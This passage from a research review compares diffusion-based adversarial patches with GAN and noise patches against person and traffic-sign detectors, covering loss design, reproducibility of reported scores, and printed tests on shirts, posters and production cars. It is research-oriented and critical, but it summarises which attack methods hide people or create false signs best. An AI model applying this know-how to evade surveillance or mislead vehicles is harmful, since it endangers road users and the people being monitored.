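Other measures compare an attacked image with a clean reference. Simin Li and colleagues tested several against their participants' ratings, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, reached 0.46, while LPIPS, which many editing papers report, reached 0.11. They advise against using either to judge the naturalness of physical attacks. They suggest that measures like LPIPS may do poorly because the attack also distorts the neural network features they use. A network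 that they trained on the ratings themselves reached 0.75 on the simulated images but only 0.43 on photographs of real scenes.

Researchers still use such measures. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) make diffusion patches against models that control robots, and report SSIM, a CLIP-based quality score, total variation and a measure of the seam at the patch's edge. The seam measure comes closest to testing fit, but ordinary stickers and posters also have sharp edges.

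*MVPatch* (2023) checks a computed naturalness score against people's judgments. Raising the weight on naturalness from 1 to 3 raised the score from 35.59 to 81.01 but weakened the attack. Feedback from 20 people suggested that patches scoring above 75 generally looked more natural, and that further increases made little visible difference. A threshold like this can keep researchers from weakening an attack for an improvement that nobody sees, although it may not apply to patches made by other methods.

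Lin and colleagues and *AdvLogo* also report that their patches evade Segment and Complete, a defense that finds and removes patches. This is weak evidence that the patches look natural to people, because the defense's segmenter was trained on noise patches and may miss anything that doesn't resemble them.

### PG-ECAP: turning agreement into a training loss

Most of these measures come into use only after the patch is finished. Chaoqun Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch*, instead build agreement with the prompt and the surroundings into the optimization. Their method, PG-ECAP, appeared in November 2024. For a forest, they used the prompt "a picture full of leaf-like green colors". Stable Diffusion 2 draws a first picture from this prompt and random starting noise, and the optimizer then changes the noise to minimize

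$$L=\alpha L_{attack}+\beta L_{prompt}+\gamma L_{latent}$$

$L_{attack}$ is the detector's confidence. The other two losses limit how much the patch can change. Without them, the picture gradually stopped matching the prompt.

The prompt loss uses the denoiser's cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each location in the latent responds to each part of the prompt. PG-ECAP stores the maps from the first picture and compares them with the current ones:

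$$L_{prompt}=1-\underset{i,j}{\text{mean}}\;\cos\big(\mathcal A_{i,j},\,\mathcal A_{i,j}^{init}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal A_{i,j}$ is the map at denoising step $i$ and layer $j$, $\mathcal A_{i,j}^{init}$ is the stored version, and the cosine is calculated as in CLIP similarity. The loss is zero when the prompt acts on the same places as before. It does not directly constrain the colors or textures there.

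The latent loss compares the clean latent with that of the first picture:

$$L_{latent}=1-e^{-(z_0-z_0^{init})^2}$$

If the formula applies to each entry separately, a change of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.01, a change of 1 gives 0.63 and a change of 3 gives nearly 1. Because the loss levels off, its gradient falls from 0.86 at a change of 0.7 to less than 0.001 at a change of 3. The loss can therefore keep most of the picture nearly unchanged while letting a few entries change a great deal.

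Both losses measure how much the patch differs from the first picture and don't use an image of the scene, so the surroundings influence the patch only through the prompt. If the first picture has the wrong shade of green for a particular forest, the losses help preserve that mistake. Comparing the patch's colors with a photograph of the scene would test the fit more directly.

Increasing the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ made the patches look more natural but weakened the attack on YOLOv5. Chaoqun Li and colleagues settled on $\alpha=1$, $\beta=5$ and $\gamma=0.1$.

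Ten people rated how well each of the T-shirts, which carried patterns from nine methods, matched a green natural background on a scale from 1 (completely inconsistent) to 7 (highly consistent). PG-ECAP scored 5.56 on average, and the runner-up scored 3.00.

The gap is large, but only PG-ECAP had a prompt written for that background. The result shows that a leafy green pattern requested in the prompt can survive the attack's optimization, which is an achievement because patches drift easily. The study didn't include the initial, unoptimized picture, so it doesn't show how much the attack reduced the fit. Matching colors is also a narrow measure of fit. A shirt with a dog on it fits a forest poorly by this measure, but people don't find such shirts strange on hikers. The researchers also filmed people wearing a leaf-green shirt in a lobby and a hallway, where there was no forest for its colors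 to match.

Adapting the patch to a new place requires only a new prompt. With prompts for a desert grid and an ocean-like pattern, YOLOv5's mAP averaged 19.9%, compared with 16.00% for the leaf pattern and 91.5% without a patch, so changing the scene weakened the attack only slightly. Chaoqun Li and colleagues show pictures of the desert and ocean patterns but give no ratings of how well they fit their surroundings.

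## Attack success compared with GAN patches and noise patches

Papers on diffusion patches usually compare them with the GAN patch NAP and with a noise patch, either AdvPatch or the newer T-SEA, which is designed to transfer from its surrogate detector to others. The tests in this section are digital, meaning that the researchers pasted patches into photographs. A lower AP or mAP means a stronger attack. Several later papers call the patch by Lin and colleagues DM-NAP, and this section does the same.

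### What a harmless picture does

Detectors miss some people regardless of which patch is used, so the table compares Lin and colleagues' attack results with those of two controls: random noise and an unoptimized picture from their diffusion model. It also lists the results for each patch's surrogate detector separately from those for the other eight detectors.

| Patch | Surrogate | mAP on the surrogate | Average on the other eight | Average on all nine |
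|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | none | – | – | 72.78% |
| Unoptimized picture | none | – | – | 66.21% |
| AdvPatch | YOLOv2 | 2.68% | 22.0% | 19.86% |
| DM-NAP | YOLOv2 | 11.62% | 44.9% | 41.18% |
| NAP | YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67% | 40.5% | 36.99% |
| DM-NAP | YOLOv4-tiny | 8.45% | 42.1% | 38.35% |
| DM-NAP ensemble | all nine | – | – | 32.35% |

NAP lowers the average across nine detectors by 63 points, but an unoptimized picture lowers it by 34, so more than half of NAP's effect comes from putting any picture on the person. The same is true of the best DM-NAP patch made for a single detector. AdvPatch lowers the average by 80 points, so a smaller share of its effect comes from the presence of a picture.

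### DM-NAP against NAP

None of the nine single-detector patches from Lin and colleagues has a lower average than NAP, although they write that these results show a stronger attack than NAP. Their ensemble patch does have a lower average, but it was made with the gradients of all nine detectors, while NAP was made with those of one. All of the ensemble's scores are therefore white-box results. AdvPatch, with a single surrogate, still beats the ensemble by more than 12 points.

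The claim is better supported when both methods attack the same surrogate. Hu and colleagues made NAP patches for six of the nine detectors, and their tests match those of Lin and colleagues well. Jun-Cheng Chen co-wrote both papers, both teams resized the same test images to 416 by 416 pixels, and five of the six NAP scores reported in both papers are identical. Each black-box figure in the next table is the average over the other five detectors.

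| Surrogate | White-box, NAP | White-box, DM-NAP | Black-box, NAP | Black-box, DM-NAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.06% | 11.62% | 40.7% | 41.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 34.93% | 28.53% | 50.7% | 39.8% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02% | 8.31% | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| YOLOv4 | 22.63% | 14.47% | 53.4% | 58.8% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67% | 8.45% | 40.2% | 40.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47% | 37.81% | 37.0% | 44.9% |

DM-NAP is stronger than NAP on all six surrogate detectors, by 0.2 to 8.2 points. On detectors the patch was not made for, DM-NAP is clearly stronger only when YOLOv3 is the surrogate, and NAP is stronger for four of the other five surrogates. The diffusion model seems to help the optimizer fit a particular detector without making the patch more likely to fool a different one.

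Some of these gaps are smaller than the variation between runs of the same method. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) gives results for three NAP patches that differ only in their starting point. On YOLOv4-tiny, their mean mAP is 14.95%, with a standard deviation of 4.44 points. The published NAP score of 8.67% is the best of the three, and the other two must have scored about 18% each. DM-NAP's lead of 0.22 points on this detector is negligible by comparison, and a different starting point could also reverse most of the black-box gaps.

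A method no better than its rival would win on all six surrogates only once in 64 tries, so luck is a less likely explanation for that result. But this calculation assumes one attempt per detector. Hu and colleagues optimized each patch further for their final version, and Lin and colleagues describe their results as the best available, so both sets of scores may reflect some selection.

Diffusion has a clearer advantage when patches are trained on several detectors. Hu and colleagues trained a NAP patch on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and YOLOv4-tiny together, which left the three at an average of 34.5%. The DM-NAP ensemble patch left them at 21.2%, even though it targeted six more detectors at the same time. This fits Hu and colleagues' suspicion that a GAN's latent space is too limited to meet many demands at once. However, this compares only one patch from each method, and the NAP ensemble patch may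 have had a bad starting point. It left YOLOv2 at 49.42%, while a NAP patch trained without gradients from YOLOv2 left it at 34.68%.

### AdvLogo: close to a noise patch on unfamiliar detectors

For *AdvLogo*, Miao and colleagues made an AdvPatch, a NAP patch and an AdvLogo patch for each of seven detectors, then tested every patch on all seven. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, AdvLogo clearly beat NAP, leaving a black-box average of 44.13% against 62.04%. With Faster R-CNN the two were almost level, at 54.93% and 55.44%, and AdvPatch was far stronger than either, at 28.78%. Averaging over all seven surrogates gives a fuller picture:

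| Patch | Average white-box mAP | Average black-box mAP |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 13.0% | 46.8% |
| AdvLogo | 34.5% | 47.9% |
| NAP | 57.4% | 60.0% |

AdvPatch was the strongest patch on every surrogate, but it lost much of that advantage on other detectors. Its average mAP rose by 34 points from the surrogates to the other detectors, compared with 13 points for AdvLogo. AdvLogo had the better black-box average when the surrogate was YOLOv3, YOLOv4-tiny or YOLOv5.

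The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice between these two methods. AdvPatch's black-box average varied by 30 points, from 28.8% with Faster R-CNN to 59.0% with YOLOv4-tiny, while the overall averages of AdvPatch and AdvLogo differed by one point. AdvLogo would have ranked well ahead of AdvPatch if YOLOv4-tiny had been the only surrogate, and far behind it if Faster R-CNN had been.

### BadPatch: level by one score, far behind by another

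Wang and colleagues report results for four patches made for YOLOv4-tiny, which allows a direct comparison. Black-box figures are averages over seven other detectors.

| Patch | White-box AP | White-box ASR | Black-box AP | Black-box ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized source picture | 47.8% | 36.9% | 56.5% | 28.1% |
| T-SEA | 12.2% | 56.8% | 20.9% | 40.9% |
| NAP | 13.7% | 78.9% | 48.1% | 37.1% |
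| DM-NAP | 15.6% | 75.0% | 47.8% | 36.0% |
| BadPatch | 9.2% | 79.1% | 42.1% | 40.8% |

On the surrogate, BadPatch's ASR is 0.2 points higher than NAP's, a difference of perhaps one or two people in the 288 test images. BadPatch needed a second run to reach this ASR. After one run, when the patch was still closer to its description, its ASR was 75.5%, lower than NAP's. BadPatch's lead in AP is more convincing, and it already had a smaller lead after one run, with an AP of 12.3% against NAP's 13.7%.

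On the other detectors, T-SEA and BadPatch have almost the same ASR, but AP is half as high with T-SEA. This may be because AP also falls when a detector draws confident boxes where there is nobody. These boxes lower precision but do not count toward ASR, since they hide no one. Wang and colleagues do not report how often this happened. ASR is more relevant for someone who wants to avoid being detected, although it depends on the threshold of 0.5.

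Averages can also hide a failure on one detector. On YOLOv4, T-SEA succeeded 48.7% of the time and BadPatch only 25.5%. On YOLOv7-tiny, NAP succeeded 17.5% of the time and DM-NAP 18.4%, compared with 18.4% for the unoptimized source picture. Optimizing the patches on YOLOv4-tiny seems not to have made them more effective on YOLOv7-tiny.

Wang and colleagues also made patches for several detectors at once. The detectors' average AP was 22.1% with BadPatch and 43.5% with DM-NAP, and both methods used all the detectors in the comparison to make their patches. The 32.3% figure for NAP covers only the two detectors used to make it, so it should not be ranked with the other two.

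### Diff-NAT: a lead without a noise patch to measure it against

Yan and colleagues compared Diff-NAT with seven other methods on six detectors. Diff-NAT had the lowest white-box AP on all six, from 4.37% on YOLOv2 to 31.99% on Faster R-CNN. It beat the next-best method by 0.9 to 7.3 points.

Diff-NAT also transferred well. Its black-box average was lower than DM-NAP's for all five surrogates with DM-NAP results, by 1.9 points with YOLOv4-tiny and 16.1 with Faster R-CNN. It was also 2.0 to 6.6 points lower than NAP's for the four surrogates with NAP results. Diff-NAT could still do worse than NAP on an individual detector. With patches made for YOLOv3-tiny, YOLOv3 scored 50.95% against Diff-NAT's patch but only 28.81% against NAP's.

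Diff-NAT was compared with seven other methods, but not with AdvPatch or T-SEA. Its 4.37% on YOLOv2 is within the range that other papers report for AdvPatch (2.13% to 5.66%), which suggests that it can match a noise patch on its own surrogate. It is unknown whether it can do so on other detectors.

### Other photographs

A patch may overfit to the photographs used to make it, as well as to the detector. Researchers check for the first problem by testing the patch on a second dataset, but they usually keep the same surrogate detector, so the result is still white-box.

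Lin and colleagues compared NAP and DM-NAP patches on the YOLOv4-tiny detector, using INRIA and MPII, a collection of photographs of people in various activities. When both patches were trained on INRIA images, NAP was stronger on MPII, where it lowered mAP to 0.51%, compared with 2.38% for DM-NAP. It was also stronger on a mixture of the two datasets, at 2.69% compared with 4.99%. DM-NAP was stronger in all six comparisons in which the training images came from MPII or the mixture. For example, a DM-NAP patch trained on MPII lowered mAP on INRIA to 15.59%, compared with 22.05% for NAP.

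Small differences in these results are hard to trust. Both methods did better on MPII when trained on INRIA images than on MPII's own, although training on matching data should help. NAP left 0.51% with INRIA images and 7.92% with MPII images, while DM-NAP left 2.38% and 6.10%. INRIA images may be better for making patches, but Hu and colleagues also changed the starting point when they changed the training set, so chance could explain the NAP results.

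Wang and colleagues tested patches made for YOLOv4-tiny on 569 images from MPII, 729 from COCO and 1,000 from the internet. BadPatch was the strongest on all three sets by both AP and ASR. Its ASR was 2.5, 3.9 and 3.7 points higher than NAP's, so its lead is more convincing here than on INRIA. DM-NAP was slightly weaker than NAP on each set.

Yan and colleagues found the opposite order for DM-NAP and NAP. They tested YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 on images from COCO, from surveillance cameras and from their own collection. DM-NAP beat NAP in five of the six combinations, and Diff-NAT beat both in all six. Diff-NAT's lead over DM-NAP was 9.1 points with YOLOv3 on their own images, but only about half a point in two other combinations.

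### Detectors with a defense

A defense can change which patch works best, because many defenses look for the kind of pattern found in noise patches. When Lin and colleagues added the Segment and Complete (SAC) defense to YOLOv2, the mAP rose from 2.68% to 24.53% under AdvPatch and from 12.06% to 16.32% under NAP. It stayed at 11.62% under DM-NAP, which made DM-NAP the strongest attack of the three.

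Miao and colleagues report a similar change in their black-box results. Without SAC, AdvPatch was slightly ahead of AdvLogo. With SAC running, AdvLogo did better, averaging 48.3% over all seven surrogates compared with 55.3% for AdvPatch (lower means a stronger attack). AdvPatch kept its lead only when Faster R-CNN was the surrogate.

The benchmark of Zheng and colleagues is less favorable to diffusion patches. DM-NAP was a weak attack in their tests even without a defense. AdvPatch was the stronger attack under five of six defenses, and the two were nearly equal under the sixth, with person APs of 74.36% and 74.01%. Four of the defenses raised person AP against DM-NAP by less than three points, but the patch had lowered AP so little that they had little to restore.

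### The same patch with different scores

Many of these comparisons depend on how well the researchers reproduced someone else's method. The YOLOv4-tiny scores below show how much the results can vary. All are white-box results on INRIA, so in principle the scores within each row should be nearly the same.

| Patch | Paper that introduced it | *AdvLogo* | Wang and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
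|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 8.67% | 57.58% | 13.7% | 23.70% |
| DM-NAP | 8.45% | not tested | 15.6% | 23.15% |
| AdvLogo | 22.51% | 22.51% | not tested | 78.17% |

Scores for the same method differ between papers by more than most of the margins the papers report between methods. Yan and colleagues report a score of 9.64% for Diff-NAT and 23.15% for DM-NAP, where lower is better. But Lin and colleagues' own paper reports 8.45% for DM-NAP, which would put it ahead of Diff-NAT.

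#### A different YOLOv4-tiny?

In their comparison, Yan and colleagues list 24 scores for NAP, from four surrogates and six test detectors. Twenty match those of Hu and colleagues to the second decimal, and the four that differ are all on YOLOv4-tiny. The listed DM-NAP scores are within about one point of the originals on the other five detectors, but all those on YOLOv4-tiny are higher, by 1.0 to 14.7 points.

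The simplest explanation is that Yan and colleagues used a different implementation of YOLOv4-tiny, or different weights. If so, the NAP and DM-NAP patches were optimized against one version of the detector and tested on another, which makes their 23.70% and 23.15% closer to black-box results, while Diff-NAT's 9.64% would be a true white-box result. It would then be unfair to compare Diff-NAT's 9.64% with either DM-NAP figure, because the 8.45% comes from a different detector and the 23.15% from a patch optimized against a different detector. DM-NAP's two figures may also differ because they come from different versions of the method, since Yan and colleagues cite the 2025 version of the paper and the 8.45% comes from the 2023 version.

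#### Attacks that barely worked

The 78.17% for AdvLogo is a different problem, because the attack apparently failed. In Miao and colleagues' own tests, an unoptimized dog picture left YOLOv4-tiny at 78.13%. The patch that Yan and colleagues tested was also weaker on its own surrogate than on any of the five other detectors, although optimization should make it strongest there. Yan and colleagues generated their own patches at 256 by 256 pixels, while Miao and colleagues used 512 by 512. If AdvLogo also ran at the smaller size, that might be enough to explain the failure, since the same change weakened Diff-NAT by 32 points in an ablation. The reproduction was much closer on YOLOv3, at 45.13% against the original 43.01%.

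NAP shows the same pattern in Miao and colleagues' results. Of their seven NAP patches, the one made for YOLOv4 was the weakest on YOLOv4, and the one made for SSD was the weakest on SSD. AdvLogo's large average lead over NAP therefore comes partly from NAP patches that hardly worked. Compared with the scores Hu and colleagues published for NAP, AdvLogo would do worse on four of the five detectors that both papers tested. But that comparison is also unreliable, because the two teams' test conditions may not have been equally difficult.

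#### Ordinary variation

Some of the spread also appears in Hu and colleagues' own experiments. Their white-box scores for NAP on YOLOv4-tiny included 8.67% for the main dog patch, 25.16% for a peacock and between 34% and 40% for anime faces from another GAN. When they varied the patch's size relative to the person's box, the score was 17.27% at the default scale of 0.2, 36.82% at 0.15 and 74.60% at 0.1. Scores of 13.7% and 23.70% are well within this range, but 57.58% is hard to reach without a much smaller patch.

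Wang and colleagues padded their images to 640 by 640 pixels, whereas Hu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues resized theirs to 416 by 416, which distorts the proportions. This affects the results even for patches that involve no attack, such as a square of random noise, which left YOLOv4-tiny at 78.15% in Lin and colleagues' tests and 60.4% in Wang and colleagues' tests. On YOLOv7-tiny, Lin and colleagues' figure was the lower of the two, at 48.81% compared with 79.8%.

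Results for noise patches also vary from paper to paper. An AdvPatch made for YOLOv2 left Faster R-CNN at between 38.3% and 39.4% in separate tests by Hu et al., Miao et al. and Wang et al., but the same kind of patch left YOLOv4 at 12.89%, 48.49% and 46.3%. If differences between the patches were the main cause, the Faster R-CNN results should vary too, so the papers probably used different versions of YOLOv4.

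*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proposes fixed settings for some of these choices. It requires an intersection over union of 0.5 and tests each patch at the scale used in training. The confidence threshold is 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for open-vocabulary detectors, which can look for objects named in a prompt. *AdvLogo* would not meet the scale requirement, because Miao and colleagues trained at 0.15 and tested at 0.2. Fixed settings would not remove chance differences caused by the starting point. To account for them, researchers would have to make several patches with each method and report the spread, as Hu and colleagues did in their supplement.

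### Which rankings hold up

Noise patches transfer better than NAP as measured by AP. AdvPatch had a lower average black-box AP than NAP in the tests of Lin and colleagues (22.0% against 40.5%), Miao and colleagues (46.8% against 60.0%) and Wang and colleagues (35.7% against 48.1%, on the same seven detectors as before). The three teams used different detectors, image sizes and surrogates, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the size of any one gap. AdvPatch's advantage is much smaller by ASR (40.5% against 37.1%), which only one of these papers reports.

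The evidence that noise patches work better than diffusion patches is also fairly strong, but it has more exceptions. On unfamiliar detectors, AP under AdvPatch was half that under DM-NAP, and AP under T-SEA was half that under BadPatch. However, AdvLogo came within about a point of AdvPatch, and BadPatch matched T-SEA in ASR. No team has shown a diffusion patch clearly outperforming a noise patch overall on detectors it was not made for, except when those detectors also had a defense.

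NAP and DM-NAP are too close to rank. DM-NAP does better on the surrogate detector in its own paper, but Wang and colleagues report NAP ahead there on both AP and ASR. In both papers, the two methods are within two points of each other when patches trained on YOLOv4-tiny are tested on other detectors. Replacing the GAN with a diffusion model has not by itself made the attack measurably better at fooling detectors it was not trained on.

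The ranking of AdvLogo, BadPatch and Diff-NAT by attack success is unknown. Yan and colleagues did not include BadPatch in their comparison, and their AdvLogo results include at least one failed attack. The YOLOv4-tiny results for BadPatch (9.2%) and Diff-NAT (9.64%) are not directly comparable because they come from different image sizes, patch shapes and possibly different detector weights. Diff-NAT consistently outperforms DM-NAP, but no other team has yet confirmed this.

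Researchers have meanwhile continued to develop stronger patches without reference to diffusion. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) introduces TriPatch, which combines several patches on one person. On INRIA, it lowered mAP to 0.89% for YOLOv2 and 28.40% for Faster R-CNN. The paper compares TriPatch with AdvPatch, T-SEA, NAP and two other methods, none of which uses a diffusion model.

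## From the screen to a printed object

The attack scores in the previous section come from patches pasted digitally into photographs. The printer, the lighting and the camera all alter a printed patch before it reaches the detector. Expectation over transformations simulates some of these changes during training, but a patch can still be much less effective once printed.

### What printing and filming change

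A printer can't reproduce every color that a screen can show, and saturated colors are the hardest to print accurately. Some patch makers therefore add a non-printability score to the loss, which penalizes colors that the printer can't reproduce. Daylight, lamps and the camera then shift the colors again. On cloth, folds hide parts of the patch and distort the rest.

Distance and angle reduce the number of pixels that the patch fills. If $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, a patch of width $W$ at distance $d$, turned by an angle $\theta$, is about

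$$n=\frac{fW\cos\theta}{d}$$

pixels wide in the image. With $f=1{,}000$, a plausible value for a webcam, a patch 40 centimeters wide fills 200 pixels at two meters and 44 at nine. Turning it by 60 degrees halves its width.

Each camera pixel records the average color of the area it covers, which is about 2 millimeters wide at two meters and 9 millimeters at nine. Averaging over a width $w$ multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every $p$ millimeters by

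$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi w/p)}{\pi w/p}\right|$$

Stripes that repeat every 10 millimeters keep 94% of their contrast at two meters but only 11% at nine. Stripes that repeat every 100 millimeters keep 99% even at nine meters. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, point out that resizing the image for the detector mixes colors the same way distance does.

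### Should picture-like patches suffer less?

The argument that they should has three premises:

1. Printing and filming remove fine detail but preserve broad shapes and colors.
2. Noise patches need fine detail to fool a detector.
3. Diffusion patches rely on broad shapes and colors instead.

The first premise is sound for blur and distance, but folds and steep angles distort broad shapes too.

The second is doubtful. Methods for making noise patches usually penalize total variation, so the patches already contain large areas of similar color. Bagley and colleagues also merged the pixels of a finished noise patch into flat-colored regions. YOLOv2's AP was 30.64% with this patch, compared with 24.97% with AdvPatch and 92.23% with random noise, so the patch was still a strong attack without its finest detail.

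They then made patches from such regions throughout training, while the optimizer adjusted the colors and boundaries. Their best patch lowered AP to 16.28%. This comparison favors the new method, because they tried up to 216 combinations of settings for it. Even so, a coarse patch can evidently be strong without resembling anything recognizable. If coarse patterns survive filming better, patch makers can produce them without a diffusion model.

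The third premise has the least support. A picture of a dog contains fur and whiskers, and much of the attack could be hidden in them. In the classifier experiments of Collins and colleagues, guided pictures that looked natural carried the attack in a faint perturbation. When Ma and colleagues tested defenses against DiffSign, strong JPEG compression and median blur partly stopped it, but reducing the number of color levels did not. So DiffSign seems to depend on some of the detail that compression and blur remove.

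Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe pictures from text-to-image models as inherently robust in the physical world. They say DiffSign needs fewer random transformations during training, and report that it takes 27 minutes to make a patch, compared with 47 and 63 minutes for two attacks that optimize pixels. They cite the NDD attack as evidence of this robustness, but Sato and colleagues found their own printed pictures less reliable at different distances. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons for DiffSign's robustness are poorly understood.

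Researchers could test the second and third premises without a printer by applying the same blur to a diffusion patch, a GAN patch and a noise patch of similar strength, then measuring how much strength each one loses.

### Printed shirts and person detectors

Lin and colleagues filmed two people moving around roughly two meters from a webcam and ran YOLOv4-tiny on the video. They calculated mAP only for people wearing an adversarial T-shirt. The text reports 23.33% indoors and 22.72% outdoors, but the table also lists a weaker attack for each setting, at 28.80% and 24.50%.

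The table also compares DM-NAP with NAP in two scenes. The detector's mAP was 21.21% and 27.45% with DM-NAP, and 25.00% and 33.21% with NAP, so DM-NAP was the stronger attack by 3.8 and 5.8 points. This is the only printed test described here that compares a diffusion patch with a GAN patch.

Both patches did much worse than in digital tests, where they cut the same detector's score to below 9%. Printing may not account for the whole difference, because the people and scenes also changed. The printed patches probably did more than cover part of the wearer, since the detector still scored 63.84% with an unoptimized picture in digital tests, but Lin and colleagues give no score for a shirt printed with an ordinary picture.

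A minute of webcam video at 30 frames per second contains 1,800 frames, but they show the same two people, and neighboring frames are nearly identical. A lead of four to six points could therefore come from how one person moved or how one shirt folded. The effect of being outdoors is also uncertain, since it made no clear difference to Lin and colleagues' patch, while He and colleagues' guided patch hid far fewer people outdoors.

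Wang and colleagues used more people and places. For their dataset, AdvT-shirt-1K, they printed nine BadPatch designs on T-shirts and took 1,131 photographs with 20 participants. The settings include a laboratory, a cafeteria, a subway station and a shopping mall, and some photographs show groups of more than ten people. They marked the position of every person and patch so others can use the photographs to develop defenses.

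Wang and colleagues ran YOLOv5s on the dataset and plotted its detection performance at different confidence thresholds, which is more informative than a success rate at a single threshold. However, they photographed no ordinary shirts, GAN patches or noise patches for comparison. Crowds and poor light also make people harder to detect, so the graph doesn't show how much of the effect is due to the patches. They don't say which detectors they used to make the nine designs, so it is unclear whether the results are white-box or black-box. They also revised BadPatch several times during the six months it took to collect and label the photographs, so the designs may come from different versions of the method.

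Yan and colleagues appear to offer only example photographs of printed Diff-NAT patches, with no success rate. The photographs show that a patch can work, but not how often it fails.

### Printed signs and cars

A person far from the camera is harder to detect even without a patch, so distance helps an attack that hides people. It doesn't help an attack that adds a false traffic sign, because the detector must still recognize the sign when it appears smaller in the image.

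#### NDD and the Tesla

Sato and colleagues showed 11 printed NDD pictures to the windshield cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The car displayed a stop sign for eight of them (73%), even though the researchers had no access to Tesla's detector and took no special care over printing. Several of the successful pictures were blue, purple or green, or had the wrong shape.

But they had chosen the 11 pictures for their high confidence scores on other detectors, especially YOLOv5. The 73% therefore applies to pictures that had already done well in digital tests, not to NDD pictures in general. Even for a random sample of 11, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 94%. Because the results were weaker at other distances, Sato and colleagues conclude that the attack may not be an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

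#### MAGIC in the street

Xing and colleagues placed printed MAGIC patches at a bus stop, beside a road near a college and in several other places, then ran three detectors on photographs of the scenes. The detectors' confidence was generally lower than in digital tests, but the examples include successful attacks on all three. The paper gives confidence scores for individual photographs but no overall success rate. Xing and colleagues note that they tested only standard conditions, not at night, in bad weather or with noisy cameras.

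For a comparison with MAGIC, one digitally effective NDD patch was printed for each type of prompt. All of the NDD patches lost much of their effect, while the MAGIC patches kept high confidence scores. This suggests that pictures from a diffusion model don't always stay effective when printed. The comparison is uneven, however, because only the MAGIC patches had been adapted to each scene.

#### DiffSign at different distances

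Ma and colleagues ran the most systematic printed test of a diffusion patch. They filmed DiffSign posters from up to 30 meters away, at several angles and in three levels of light, and measured the share of frames in which YOLOv5 reported the target sign. The overall rate was 83.3%. For the stop sign it was 85.4% in sunshine, 74.7% under clouds and 47.8% at night, while a false speed limit sign succeeded in at least 96.6% of frames at every light level.

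They also ran other detectors on film taken in sunshine from straight ahead. The table gives three of the results; YOLOv5 is the surrogate.

| Distance | Stop sign, YOLOv5 | Stop sign, YOLOv4 | Speed limit sign, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| 5–10 m | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 80% | 93% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 99% | 44% | 94% |
| 20–25 m | 97% | 32% | 85% |
| 25–30 m | 81% | 17% | 70% |

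A single average would hide how the results varied with detector and distance. The same poster worked at almost any distance on YOLOv5 but quickly lost its effect on YOLOv4 as the distance grew. The speed limit poster had its worst result at the closest range, where blur should matter least.

A printed test can be easier than a digital one. DETR detected the false stop sign in 99% of the filmed frames, which showed the poster from the front in good light, but in only 42.0% of the digital scenes, which were more varied.

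Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars of different brands past DiffSign posters of a speed limit sign and a children-crossing sign. They made ten runs for each scenario on a sunny afternoon, and an observer checked whether the sign appeared on the car's display. The overall success rate was 97%, which would match 29 successes in 30 runs. Some cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once, so the researchers moved the car away and cleared its memory after every run. Because of this memory, a patch may need to fool the car in only a few frames of a drive. The posters fooled both cars consistently, but repeated runs with the same poster are weak evidence of how often a new DiffSign poster would work.

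Ma and colleagues also compared DiffSign with the pixel-based SIB on video of printed posters, using SIB's surrogate model, YOLOv3. DiffSign worked at distances up to 30 meters, and SIB only up to about 15. In a driving simulator, the car stopped for DiffSign in all ten runs and never for SIB or NDD. They attribute this mainly to DiffSign's longer range.

This is the best evidence from printed tests that a diffusion patch can work from farther away than a noise patch. It doesn't show that smoothness is the reason, because DiffSign may also keep more of a real sign's shape and color, which detectors have learned to recognize from afar. It is even weaker evidence about hiding people. None of these printed tests compares diffusion, GAN and noise patches under the same conditions.

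### One patch from many viewpoints

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, follow a single fixed patch as the camera moves around it. They photograph a real scene from many sides and reconstruct it with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of small colored blobs that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. They then attach the patch to an object in the reconstruction and vary the camera's position. The views in which the attack succeeds form its operational envelope:

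$$\mathcal E=\{v\in V\mid S(v)=1\}$$

Here $V$ is the set of views tested, and $S(v)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds from view $v$ and 0 otherwise.

To check the method, they took printed patches meant to make an image classifier give a particular wrong label and attached them to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 photographs per scene and rendered the reconstructed scene from the camera position of each photograph. They also made a flat overlay by warping the digital patch and pasting it onto a picture of the scene, which is close to what most digital tests do.

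| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
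| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |

Across all photographs, the printed patches succeeded 45.26% of the time and the overlays 51.72%. The overlays were a much worse predictor at close range and steep angles, where they succeeded about 60% of the time and the printed patches almost never worked. Yuan and Zhang explain that an overlay can still look as if it faces the camera when the real patch has turned away. Beyond three meters, the printed patches succeeded more often than the overlays.

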